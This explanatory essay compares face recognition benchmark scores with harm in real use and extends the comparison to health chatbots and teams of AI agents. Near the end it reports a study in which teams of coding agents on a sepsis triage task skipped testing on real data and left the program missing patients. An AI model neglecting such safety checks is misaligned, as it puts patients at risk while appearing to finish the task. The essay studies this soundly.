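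Some lawmakers no longer rely on police to treat a match as only a lead. Under an Indiana law that took effect in 2026, police who identify a suspect with face recognition may not hold a lineup unless other evidence also supports the belief that this person committed the crime. Argueta and colleagues think such a law might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests. The law requires this evidence before the witness sees the suspect's face, when a mistaken choice can still be avoided. The law's effect will depend on what counts as other evidence. A phone record placing the suspect at the scene would be a real check, but a second officer's opinion that the two faces look alike would add very little.

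## Whether benchmark accuracy can stand in for testing in the setting of use

Reviewers, witnesses and investigators all influence whether an innocent person goes to jail after a face search, but public debate often focuses on the software's score in a benchmark, a standard test run on many models under the same conditions. The Security Industry Association, an American trade body, defends the technology in *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns* (2021, updated July 2026), which puts the accuracy of many leading products at over 99.7%. The ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, complains that vendors use test scores to sell to government agencies and that lawmakers have tried to write minimum scores into law. A minimum score protects people only if models that meet it also do little harm in the airports, shops and police stations that use them.

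### From an error rate to expected harm

The harm to expect from one kind of error is the product of three numbers:

expected harm = people exposed to the error × error rate × average harm per error

The total is the sum of the results for false positives and misses, and all three numbers depend on the deployment mode. The error rates change with the database, the threshold and the images. A passport gate mostly exposes rightful travellers to a short delay, while a watchlist camera exposes passers-by who are not on the list to a police stop or even an arrest.

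A single accuracy figure gives at most one of the error rates, at one threshold and for one set of photographs. Two systems with the same accuracy can therefore cause very different amounts of harm.

Accuracy still matters because, if nothing else changes, halving an error rate halves the expected harm from that error. But *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that a more accurate system may be used more widely and so produce more errors in total.

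### A better gate and a worse street camera

Which model is better can depend on the task. Of two invented models, X misses fewer genuine matches and Y makes fewer false ones. X has a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in a million, which is also the rate Apple gives for unlocking a phone by face, according to Grother.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | 0.5% | 2% |
| FMR | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
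| Rejections among 10,000 rightful travellers at a gate | 50 | 200 |
| False alerts in a crowd of 24,000, with an 18,000-image watchlist | about 430 | about 4 |

X is better at the gate. Its false match rate is 100 times Y's, but even if 100 impostors tried the gate, the average number X let through would be 0.0001.

The binomial formula gives X a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of about 1.8% on the street, or 430 false alerts. X would also find slightly more of the people on the list. If ten of them walked past and the models missed them at the same rates as they missed travellers, X would miss 0.05 on average and Y 0.2. Choosing X would therefore mean about 2,800 extra false alerts for each extra listed person found, which few police forces would accept.

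This comparison is not yet fair to X, because an operator can raise its threshold. If the operator raises it until X's FMR is also 1 in 100 million, X also gives about four false alerts, but it misses more people than before. How many more depends on the model and cannot be worked out from the figures so far. The next table shows two possibilities, with an invented figure for Y at a looser threshold.

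| | FNMR at an FMR of 1 in 1 million | FNMR at an FMR of 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Model Y | 1% | 2% |
| Model X, first possibility | 0.5% | 1% |
| Model X, second possibility | 0.5% | 4% |

In the first case, X is the better model for both jobs and looked worse on the street only because of its threshold. In the second case, the buyer needs a different model for each job.

To tell these cases apart, a buyer needs each model's FNMR across the whole range of FMRs, down to the very low ones that a street camera requires, measured on images like the camera's. The buyer also needs to know whether each model's false positives grow with the database as the formula predicts, and how error rates differ between groups. The buyer can then set an acceptable rate of false alerts and compare how many listed people each model misses.

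A 2018 dispute in the United States involved a similar confusion. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to search 25,000 arrest photographs for the 535 members of Congress, and the software wrongly matched 28 of them to photographs of other people. The ACLU used the software's default threshold of 80%. Amazon replied that police should use 99%, and reported no false matches for members of Congress when it searched 850,000 photographs at that threshold.

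By the binomial formula, 28 false positives in 535 searches correspond to an FMR of about 1 in 470,000. That rate is lower than the usual targets for access control, so a setting that wrongly matched one lawmaker in 19 could have looked excellent in a verification test.

The Security Industry Association calls the ACLU's test misleading, partly because of the low threshold and partly because nothing indicated that the database held any pictures of the lawmakers. The first criticism is fair, and it assumes that a model's errors depend on its setup. The second is weaker, because most people who pass a watchlist camera are not in the database either.

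### If the best models are nearly perfect

The industry mainly argues that leading models now make so few errors that differences between groups hardly matter. According to the Security Industry Association, NIST's results from June 2026 show that each of the top 100 algorithms is over 99.5% accurate for Black men, Black women, white men and white women in US police photographs. Nearly all of these algorithms were least accurate for white men.

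McLaughlin and Castro (2020) had already called the best algorithms' differences between groups "vanishingly small" in *The Critics Were Wrong*, a report for the technology think tank ITIF. NIST partly supported this claim when it announced the 2019 study, noting that the search algorithms with the most equal false positive rates were also among the most accurate.

However, the trade body's figures for the four groups count only misses. It defines accuracy here as the share of same-person pairs that an algorithm matches when the threshold gives an FMR of about 1 in a million, though the text sometimes mistakenly calls this share a false negative rate. The leading algorithm's accuracy on visa photographs is 99.94%, so a gate with equally good images would reject about six of every 10,000 rightful travellers.

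But this FMR is the same as model X's. If the binomial formula holds for the algorithm, it would also give about 430 false alerts in the crowd of 24,000. An operator would choose a stricter threshold for the street and need to know the algorithm's accuracy at that threshold.

The largest differences between groups are in false matches. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the top algorithm in NIST's verification tests in March 2025 had a false match rate 358 times as high for West African women over 65 (roughly 1 in 50) as for East European men aged 35 to 50 (roughly 1 in 15,000). An algorithm can therefore be among the most accurate and still have very unequal false match rates, even though NIST observed that the most equal algorithms are among the most accurate.

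The Security Industry Association describes the results for the same group of women very differently. It says the top 100 algorithms are all at least 97.2% accurate for them, the group with the lowest accuracy of the 50. NIST's summary tables divide false matches into 50 groups but divide misses only by region of birth, so the 97.2% is probably 100% minus the false match rate. If so, an algorithm could reach 97.2% while making a false match in as many as one of every 36 comparisons between two of these women.

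Defenders have good reasons to distrust some of the largest ratios. *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, Parker's 2020 analysis for the same trade body, points out that one accurate algorithm had an FMR of about 1% for people born in Somalia but 0.07% for people born in neighbouring Ethiopia. The trade body attributes the difference to visa fraud. If one person applies under two names, the test counts a correct match between the photographs as a false one. The trade body says NIST now excludes the Somali data.

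The Federation of American Scientists also warns that ratios between small groups are unreliable. It quotes the chief scientist of a face recognition company, who puts the difference between racial groups in practice at a factor of about 1.5. That figure comes from a private communication, so outsiders cannot check it. Even with Somalia excluded, the false match rate among the top ten algorithms was on average about 23 times as high for West Africans as for East Europeans.

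Parker also argues that a large ratio can hide small rates. In one NIST example, the FMR was 0.01% for white men, 0.025% for Black men and 0.1% for Black women, so even the highest was only one in a thousand. This is a good argument for a gate, where few impostors try to get through, but it fails for a long watchlist. If the list held 1,000 Black women and each comparison had an FMR of 0.1%, an unlisted Black woman would have a 63% chance of a false alert. An unlisted white man compared with 1,000 white men, at an FMR of 0.01%, would have about a 10% chance.

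Even with very accurate algorithms, the threshold can determine which group gets more false positives. McLaughlin and Castro examined ten of the most accurate search algorithms in NIST's tests. At least six of them produced more false positives for Black men than for white men at one threshold and fewer at another.

When McLaughlin and Castro estimated errors in a real city, they had to assume facts that a benchmark does not supply. San Diego police ran 25,102 searches of 1.8 million custody photographs in 2018. McLaughlin and Castro assumed that half of the people searched for were in the database, that the images were as good as NIST's, and that police used a threshold with a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1 in 1,000. On those assumptions, a leading algorithm would have produced 13 false positives and 33 misses. Without a threshold, all 12,551 searches for absent people would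 have returned strangers. The researchers could not check their estimate because the police had not tracked the results.

Asked how accurate face recognition is, Grother said in a June 2026 talk that a search will succeed every time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality problems are limited. Even then he added caveats, including twins, demographics and the details of the application. The people a watchlist camera records are usually not in the database, and an investigator's security footage may be too poor in quality.

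The defenders are right that errors would do little harm anywhere if every error rate were low enough, for every group and on images as poor as those in use, but how low the rates must be depends on whether the model is used for verification or search. To expect fewer than one false alert when searching a crowd of 24,000 against a list of 18,000 images, an operator needs a false match rate below about 1 in 430 million, which is more than 400 times stricter than the setting used for the trade body's percentages.

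### Predicting a search from one-to-one results

A benchmark can report the FMR for every pair of demographic groups instead of a single number. NIST's formula can then convert these rates into a predicted FPIR for each group in a search. In the experiment by Drozdowski and colleagues, the predicted ratio between women's and men's FPIRs was very close to the measured one. For 50 groups, the table of FMRs would have 1,275 entries at each threshold. Could such a table replace a search test?

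Accuracy on a one-to-one verification benchmark could replace part of a test in the setting of use for some algorithms, namely those that search by comparing the submitted face with each stored face separately. Algorithms that search in other ways still need search tests, and a buyer cannot tell from a table of one-to-one results which kind of algorithm it describes.

The table also lacks information that a ranking depends on. This is why Bhatta, King and colleagues found that the order of groups in a search without a threshold differed from the order in verification.

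Suppose blurred photographs from group A score low against everyone, while blurred photographs from group B score low only against the right person. Strangers are then more likely to outrank the right person in searches for people in group B. The two groups could still have the same FMR and FNMR if strangers scored slightly higher against A's clear photographs, because those rates measure how often scores cross a threshold, regardless of which scores belong to the same search.

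Even where the prediction works, the operator has to supply the size and make-up of the database and the numbers of people searched for, all of which come from the setting. The prediction also gives only a number of errors, and estimating harm from it requires knowing what happens to people after an error. The table is therefore a reason to publish detailed benchmark results, and it can make a local search test smaller, but a single accuracy figure still cannot replace that test.

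### What local tests cannot do

Tests in the setting of use also have serious weaknesses, because they are small, expensive and hard to repeat. Even with 401 volunteers, the British test of a live system recorded only seven false alerts at one threshold that police have used. NIST measures false matches on more than a billion pairs of photographs, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A test of that size gives far better evidence about rare errors.

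A benchmark also keeps the conditions the same, which makes it possible to measure progress. Grother describes NIST's benchmark as independent, repeatable and fair, with large sets of images that developers never see. Between 2020 and 2025, the rate of misses fell about threefold in NIST's verification test and fivefold in its searches of police photographs. If a police force repeated a street trial five years later and found fewer misses, the cause could be better software, a new camera or better light.

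Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about AI in general in *Measurement to Meaning*. They consider it impractical to design a separate test for every claim about a system. They also note that methods that improve results on several benchmarks tend to help on new tasks too.

These are strong reasons to keep using benchmarks to compare models, but the best model in a comparison may still perform much worse in use than its score suggests. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of an algorithm that led NIST's test on police photographs, where it missed about 1 match in 500. When it compared photographs from a kiosk with visa photographs, it missed about 1 in 30. A border agency that chose this algorithm because it ranked first could still have far longer queues than it planned for.

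Benchmarks can reflect particular uses more closely. NIST reports search results without a threshold for police investigations and with one for automated uses such as boarding an aircraft. But Grother also states in the slides that the benchmarks are neither a certification nor a procurement decision. Because local tests have a practical weakness of their own, it makes sense to use both. The benchmark can measure rare errors and help in choosing candidate systems, and a smaller local test can measure the effects of whatever the setting changes.

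### Whether the user is to blame

Some of the worst cases seem to have little to do with the model's accuracy. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the software had matched him with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, and police arrested him without corroborating evidence. A better model could not have restored the detail missing from the picture.

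The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. It placed the systems mainly in non-white neighbourhoods, used low-quality images and trained its staff badly. One false match led staff to search an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators later banned the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years.

The industry responds by requiring better practice from users. The Security Industry Association's *SIA Principles for the Responsible and Effective Use of Facial Recognition Technology* calls for human oversight suited to the application, and in some cases for a second reviewer. In 2020 Parker said he knew of no mistaken arrest to which face recognition had contributed in more than ten years of police use, and suggested that human review might be the reason. By March 2026 the Federation of American Scientists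 had counted at least nine such arrests.

If the user is at fault for the harm in such cases, then the harm depends on training, rules about images and arrest decisions, which an accuracy benchmark does not measure. Although blaming the user may protect a vendor's reputation, it is therefore also a reason not to rely on the vendor's benchmark score.

Blame is also hard to divide between developers and users, because their contributions to the harm multiply. If a shop scans Black customers twice as often as white customers, and its software falsely matches them five times as often per scan, Black customers will have ten times as many false matches. Correcting either the shop's policy or the software would greatly reduce the gap. At Rite Aid, regulators noted both the choice of locations and higher false positive rates in stores that served mostly Black and Asian communities. Parker himself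 writes that developers and users share responsibility.

The error rate also depends partly on policy. British police, for example, reversed a stricter match threshold to get more leads, accepting less fairness in return.

### What a score entitles someone to conclude

Psychologists have long studied validity, the question of what conclusions a test score justifies. Salaudeen and colleagues apply this work to AI and quote a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same score can support one conclusion but not another. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish several kinds of validity, and most of them apply to the score of 99.94% on visa photographs.

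| Conclusion drawn from the score | Further evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model misses 0.06% of matches between photographs like those in the test, at that threshold | Little, if the test photographs are a good sample |
| A passport gate will reject few rightful travellers | Evidence that the result holds for the gate's cameras and travellers (external validity) |
| A street camera will give few false alerts | Evidence that the score predicts false alerts in a search (criterion validity) |
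| Police can use the model fairly | A definition of fair use that somebody can measure (construct validity), and evidence of what officers do with alerts (consequential validity) |

Salaudeen and colleagues add that even a perfect measurement can lead to an invalid claim if the threshold does not suit the use or the consequences of an error. The ACLU's search for members of Congress is a good example.

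Face recognition is easy to benchmark because two photographs either show the same person or they do not, and the tester usually knows which. Tests of language models often lack such a clear answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. Where the designers defined what they were measuring, almost half of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and under 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

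Bean and colleagues also describe a problem much like that of testing a street camera's software on passport portraits. Some benchmarks reuse questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

A score may also depend on the form of the test. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared results across 56 benchmarks. In some cases, results agreed more closely between benchmarks with a similar format than between benchmarks meant to measure the same ability. A user who chooses a model for its "reasoning" score might therefore get one that is good at a particular question format.

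Evaluations also often omit the people who use the system. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a review of 84 papers in which 83% of the evaluations covered technical performance, 30% human factors, and only 15% both. A purely technical evaluation of a face search would leave out the reviewer.

Researchers disagree about how much these faults matter. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that many benchmarks are "largely useless" because they lack evidence of validity. Salaudeen and colleagues think that an imperfect test can still support a narrower claim, and evidence from face recognition favours their view. NIST's one-to-one results are good evidence of how often an algorithm misses a match between good photographs, and for some algorithms they help predict false positives in a search, but they cannot establish that a police search is safe.

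The disagreement matters in practice because governments already use benchmarks in regulation. As Salaudeen and colleagues point out, the EU's AI Act lists them among the indicators for deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk and therefore carry extra duties for their developers. If the benchmarks measure something other than risk, the Act may impose those duties on the wrong developers.

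*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that evaluators state what a score is supposed to mean, which population it covers, how they ran the test and what decision it will inform before they treat a difference in scores as a difference in ability. For example, the difference between the miss rates of models X and Y (0.5% and 2%) could come entirely from their thresholds.

More detailed published results would help buyers check whether a benchmark suits their purpose. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) warns that a benchmark can measure something other than its stated goal, even when that goal matches the user's purpose, and calls for publishing results on each test item as well as the total. For face recognition, a laboratory could publish the similarity scores from each search without releasing anyone's photograph. A buyer could then calculate both error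 rates at their planned threshold, but only for the laboratory's images and database.

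## How to evaluate a face recognition system or another AI system for a particular use

A buyer who has used benchmark results to choose a model still has to test it in the setting where it will be used. For biometric systems, which recognise people by their faces, fingerprints or irises, the ISO/IEC 19795 series of international standards covers how to do this. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish the series jointly.

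### Technology, scenario and operational tests

The first part of the series, ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), defines three kinds of test.

A technology evaluation, such as one of NIST's large, repeatable tests, runs algorithms on stored images. It does not measure how travellers interact with a camera or how officers respond to results.

In a scenario evaluation, recruited volunteers use a complete system, including the camera, in a simulation of its intended use. The testers know who every volunteer is, so they can count both false positives and misses. They can also see what happens when people stand too far away or look at the floor. However, there are usually few volunteers, and they may be more patient than real users, such as travelers rushing to catch a flight.

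An operational evaluation measures a system in its real setting, with the people who pass through it. It is the most realistic of the three types of evaluation, but the testers often don't know the right answers. For example, the Metropolitan Police's log of live deployments doesn't record the people on the watchlist whom the system missed.

Most biometric tests are technology or scenario evaluations, according to ISO/IEC (2007). Some tests are hard to classify. When the National Physical Laboratory tested Corsight's software, volunteers walked through real crowds during police operations, and the laboratory later ran the software on the recorded video. This was a technology evaluation under the standard's definitions, although it was far closer to street conditions than a test on portraits. A buyer therefore needs to know both the type of test and the images it used.

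One algorithm can get different results when each use is tested separately. London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police already knew from NIST's results that their algorithm was among the better ones, according to the police web page *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*. They still had the National Physical Laboratory test it for live use, retrospective searches and phone checks. The page reports no variation between demographic groups in retrospective searches or phone checks. For live use, it reports only that some settings produce no statistically significant difference between groups.

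The standard covers only error rates and speed, not security, safety, privacy, cost, human factors or attempts to fool the system. A passport gate therefore also needs a test with masks and printed photographs, and a police system needs a study of what officers do after an alert.

### Measuring differences between groups

A newer part of the series, ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2024), covers differences between demographic groups. It requires testers to write a plan before they start. The plan must specify the groups, the error rates and the size of difference that matters. It must also include the number of people needed and the accepted risks of finding a difference that does not exist and of missing one that does.

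Stating the second risk would expose the main weakness of the British tests, which had too few volunteers to detect even some large differences.

Testers can compare two error rates by reporting either the difference or the ratio between them. As with NIST's results, a ratio means little without the rates themselves, so a buyer should ask for those too.

The standard also advises against inferring a person's group from the photograph that the system will compare. A distorting lens, for example, could change both the apparent width of a face and its similarity score. If testers had used face width to assign people to groups, they might attribute an error to the group when the lens caused it. For sex, the standard accepts only a DNA test or the person's own report.

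The standard sets no limit on differences between groups and leaves regulators and buyers to decide what is acceptable. A system can therefore have large differences even if its test followed every rule. The rules may also change. The German standards body DIN lists a revision that began in January 2025, three months after the standard was published (DIN's *Biometric performance testing and reporting*).

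### What a report on errors should state

In 2019 Grother and colleagues complained that academic papers and the press often discussed accuracy without specifying which error they meant. They recommended that any report on demographic differences state:

- the purpose of the system, such as enrolling people, verification or identification
- the stage at which the difference arises, such as the camera, the quality check or the comparison
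- the measure, such as false positives, false negatives or failures to capture a face
- any difference in how long the process takes or how hard the system is to use
- the threshold, whether it is fixed, and the false positive rate it aims for
- which group has more errors, by age, sex, race, height or a combination
- the consequences of an error, if known, and the procedure for putting it right

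The item on thresholds matters even for NIST's own summary tables for verification. For its table of misses, NIST uses a threshold that gives an overall false match rate (FMR) of 0.00001, stricter than the 0.00003 for its table of false matches. The photographs also differ, since the misses come from comparing airport photographs with portraits. A buyer who takes one column from each table is combining error rates measured at two different thresholds, while a gate would use only one at a time.

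Grother and colleagues also refuse to average results across algorithms, comparing such an average to one of the temperatures in Montreal and Miami. An agency normally uses one algorithm, so it needs the results for that one. Grother and colleagues advise system owners to test their algorithm on their own images, perhaps with help from a testing laboratory.

### Two test plans for one model

Suppose an agency wants to use one model both at a passport gate and with a live watchlist camera. The table applies NIST's list to each use, with invented targets for the gate.

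| | Passport gate | Live watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Check that a traveller is the passport's rightful holder | Find listed people in a crowd that mostly isn't listed |
| Stages to test | Taking the photograph, comparing it | Finding faces in video, searching the list, the officer's decision |
| Main measures | False non-match rate (FNMR) and failures to capture a face; FMR as a security check | False positive identification rate (FPIR), true positive identification rate (TPIR), share of alerts that are right |
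| Time and difficulty | Attempts and seconds per traveller | Length of each police stop |
| Threshold | Fixed, with an FMR of 1 in 100,000 | Fixed, with an FPIR below 1 in 1,000 for every group |
| Groups | Sex and age from the passport, region of birth, height | Sex, age and ethnicity as volunteers report them |
| Consequence and remedy | A delay; a second attempt, then an officer | A police stop; a comparison of the pictures, then an identity check |

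To test the gate, the agency can run a trial with real travellers and send everyone the gate rejects to an officer, who decides whether the passport is theirs. Suppose the agency expects the gate to reject 1% of rightful holders and would consider 2% in any group a problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 2,300 travellers in each group. A busy airport could reach this number quickly for most groups. The agency should also count how many travellers fail every attempt.

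The trial can't measure false matches, because hardly any impostors will turn up. Instead, the agency can compare each traveller's gate photograph with the passport photographs of everyone else in the same group. With 2,300 travellers, that makes about 5.3 million comparisons and, at an FMR of 1 in 100,000, about 53 false matches. Some faces will appear in several of these matches, so the estimate will be less precise than if all 53 were independent.

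For the watchlist, the agency first has to show that false alerts are rare enough in every group. If a group's true FPIR is 1 in 1,000, a test on 3,000 different people has about a 5% chance of producing no false alerts. So the agency needs to test roughly 3,000 people per group, and get no false alerts, to be reasonably confident that the rate is below a limit of 1 in 1,000. The Corsight test had 60 Black women. Testing six groups would require 18,000 volunteers, which is far too many to send past a camera.

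The agency can solve this problem with stored images. It can collect stored photographs, taken by similar cameras, of people known not to be on the watchlist, and search the actual watchlist for each person at the actual threshold. Repeating the searches with a random half of the list would show whether the false positive identification rate (FPIR) falls by half, as the binomial formula predicts for small rates. The agency can then send a smaller group of volunteers past the real camera and check whether their scores resemble those from the stored images.

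The agency can also use the volunteers to measure misses by adding their photographs to a test copy of the list. Misses are much more common than false alerts, so this test needs fewer people. About 200 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a TPIR of 90% in one group and 80% in another.

Finally, the agency needs a period of supervised real use. Staff should record every alert, whether officers stopped the person, how long the stop lasted and whether they confirmed the person's identity. They should count unconfirmed alerts separately from correct ones. Only at this stage can the agency learn how many people on the list trigger alerts at that location, and therefore how many of the alerts are correct.

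Very little of the gate trial would be useful for evaluating the watchlist. A list of 18,000 images requires a false match rate of about 1 in 18 million. At that rate, one group's 5.3 million comparisons in the trial would produce 0.3 false matches on average, too few to estimate that group's false match rate.

### How EU law separates verification from identification

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts face recognition by use. It defines biometric verification as an automated one-to-one comparison of a person's biometric data with data provided earlier. A remote biometric identification system identifies people by comparing them with a reference database, without their active involvement and typically at a distance. The Act calls such a system "real-time" if it identifies people without significant delay.

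The Act's strictest rule bans police from using real-time identification in public places, with a few exceptions. Police may use it to search for certain victims and missing people, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to look for suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, national law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it beforehand.

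Other remote identification is high-risk under the Act, including the investigative searches that police run later on recorded images. Developers of high-risk systems have duties on risk management, data quality, record keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Before anyone acts on an identification, two competent people must each confirm it, although national or EU law can exempt police and border agencies. Police may not base a decision that harms someone legally on the search result alone. Systems that only verify a claimed identity are outside this high-risk category.

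The ban has applied since February 2025, but most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until December 2027, police in the EU who run investigative searches must follow data protection law, but not the Act's rule on two reviewers. The Act does not bind police in Britain or the United States.

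The Act is right to separate verification from remote identification, since the error rates and the people at risk differ so much. But its categories do not always match the amount of harm:

- Verification can cost someone their income. Pa Edrissa Manjang lost his courier work after repeated failed selfie checks, which are one-to-one comparisons. Another part of the Act, on AI in employment, might cover such a system, but the biometric category does not.
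- The wrongful arrests in the United States came from investigative searches, which the Act treats less strictly than live cameras. There are good reasons to restrict live cameras that have nothing to do with errors, such as the surveillance of everyone who passes.
- A watchlist of 50 people and one of 18,000 are in the same category, although under the binomial formula the longer list produces about 360 times as many false alerts.
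- A phone check is difficult to classify. A person who holds still for an officer's photograph is arguably involved, but did not choose to be.

A legal category can determine which duties apply, but a buyer still has to assess the risk by looking at the threshold, the database and what happens after an error.

### Health chatbots with and without patients

Language models have no match threshold, but their results can also change with the way people use them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this in a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in Britain. (Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 language model benchmarks.)

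Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each from five options, ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants imagined having the symptoms, chose what to do and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

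When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. People without a model chose the right action about as often as those using one and were significantly better at naming a relevant condition.

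Information was lost at two points in the conversations. First, the models' responses included a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, well below the rate when the models were tested alone, partly because people left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information. Second, even when a response included a relevant condition, many users left it out of their answer. The responses included an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them right, and users were not much better than chance at picking the right ones.

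Small differences in wording could also greatly change the model's advice. When two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, one got advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Standard tests did not predict these results. The researchers scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results were at best weakly related to those of the human participants.

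In the biometric standard's terms, the exam questions resemble a technology evaluation, and the experiment with people resembles a scenario evaluation. Biometrics has a separate standard for how users affect results, ISO/IEC's *Scenario evaluation methodology for user interaction influence in biometric system performance* (2021). An incomplete first message affects a model much as a blurred probe image does, because both give it less information than it received in the laboratory.

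The experiment has two main limits. The participants were acting, so they described symptoms they had read about and felt none of the fear of a real emergency. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models are old. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had withdrawn the tested model and that its current ones answer health questions much better (The Star, *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, 2026). The current models probably do have better medical knowledge, but the models in the experiment could already give most of the answers.

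Newer studies cover parts of the question, although none of them repeats the experiment with current models:

- *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reran a different study of health chatbots on six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It kept the medical facts of 60 cases the same and changed the wording and the required form of the answer. As the title indicates, some of the failures in such tests come from the format. A low score can therefore mislead as much as a high one.
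- *CARE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models on deciding how urgently a patient needs care. They often recommended non-urgent care before they had enough information, and often rated urgent cases as non-urgent. They also often sent people who could have looked after themselves to a doctor.
- *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 American adults either a chatbot with minimal instructions or one of two versions designed to prepare people for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the designed versions as more comprehensive and about equally safe, and their users more often felt prepared. The study did not test whether people reached the right diagnosis.

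*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests skip the stage when patients describe their problem. Doctors do much of their work at that stage. In a classic study it cites, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 patients. A chatbot that asks better questions might therefore close much of the gap without more medical knowledge.

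### AI agents alone and in teams

How people organise AI agents can matter as much as how they talk to a chatbot. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, for example by writing and running code. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which every agent used the same model. It tested five Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

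In one task, the agents had to write a program to choose which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

No agent could both catch 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost within $1,000. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% of the cases means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to $1,445. Staying within $1,000 means treating at most 14 people, which would miss at least half of the cases. The agents had to decide which goal to give up, much as a police force does when it sets a match threshold.

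Each team had a manager, which divided up the work, and eight coders. The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent's programs did, and the table shows the difference in percentage points. It also gives results for a second task, which was to write a news recommender that attracted readers while avoiding misinformation. The safety score for this task was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

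| Model | Team's shortfall, sepsis | Team's shortfall, news |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points | 3 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point | 12 to 17 points |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer who tested only single agents, or only the news task, would not have expected its sepsis result.

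The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it once they noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but the researchers did not assign them at random, so this does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap. In the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant.

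Group chats and having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was both to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it. This brought the teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task, but only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

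The study covers models from one company, and some of the researchers work there. It also measures a team's safety relative to a single agent's behavior. Teams that caught fewer sepsis cases usually spent less money, so they came closer to their other goal. Because the teams were told that a missed case was fatal, it is reasonable to call their choice less safe, but the same shift could be acceptable in a task with milder consequences.

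### Where the comparison with biometrics breaks down

The features that determine harm in face recognition have rough counterparts in both studies.

| | Face recognition | Health chatbot | Team of agents (sepsis task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode of use | Verification or search | Full scenario, or conversation with a user | One agent, or a manager and eight coders |
| Threshold | Score needed for a match | How serious symptoms must seem before the model advises urgent care | How likely sepsis must seem before the program recommends treatment |
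| Base rate | Share of searches for people in the database | Share of users who have an emergency | Share of patients who have sepsis |
| Person affected | Traveller, passer-by or person in the database | The user, and other patients if too many people go to hospital | The patient, who never deals with the agents |

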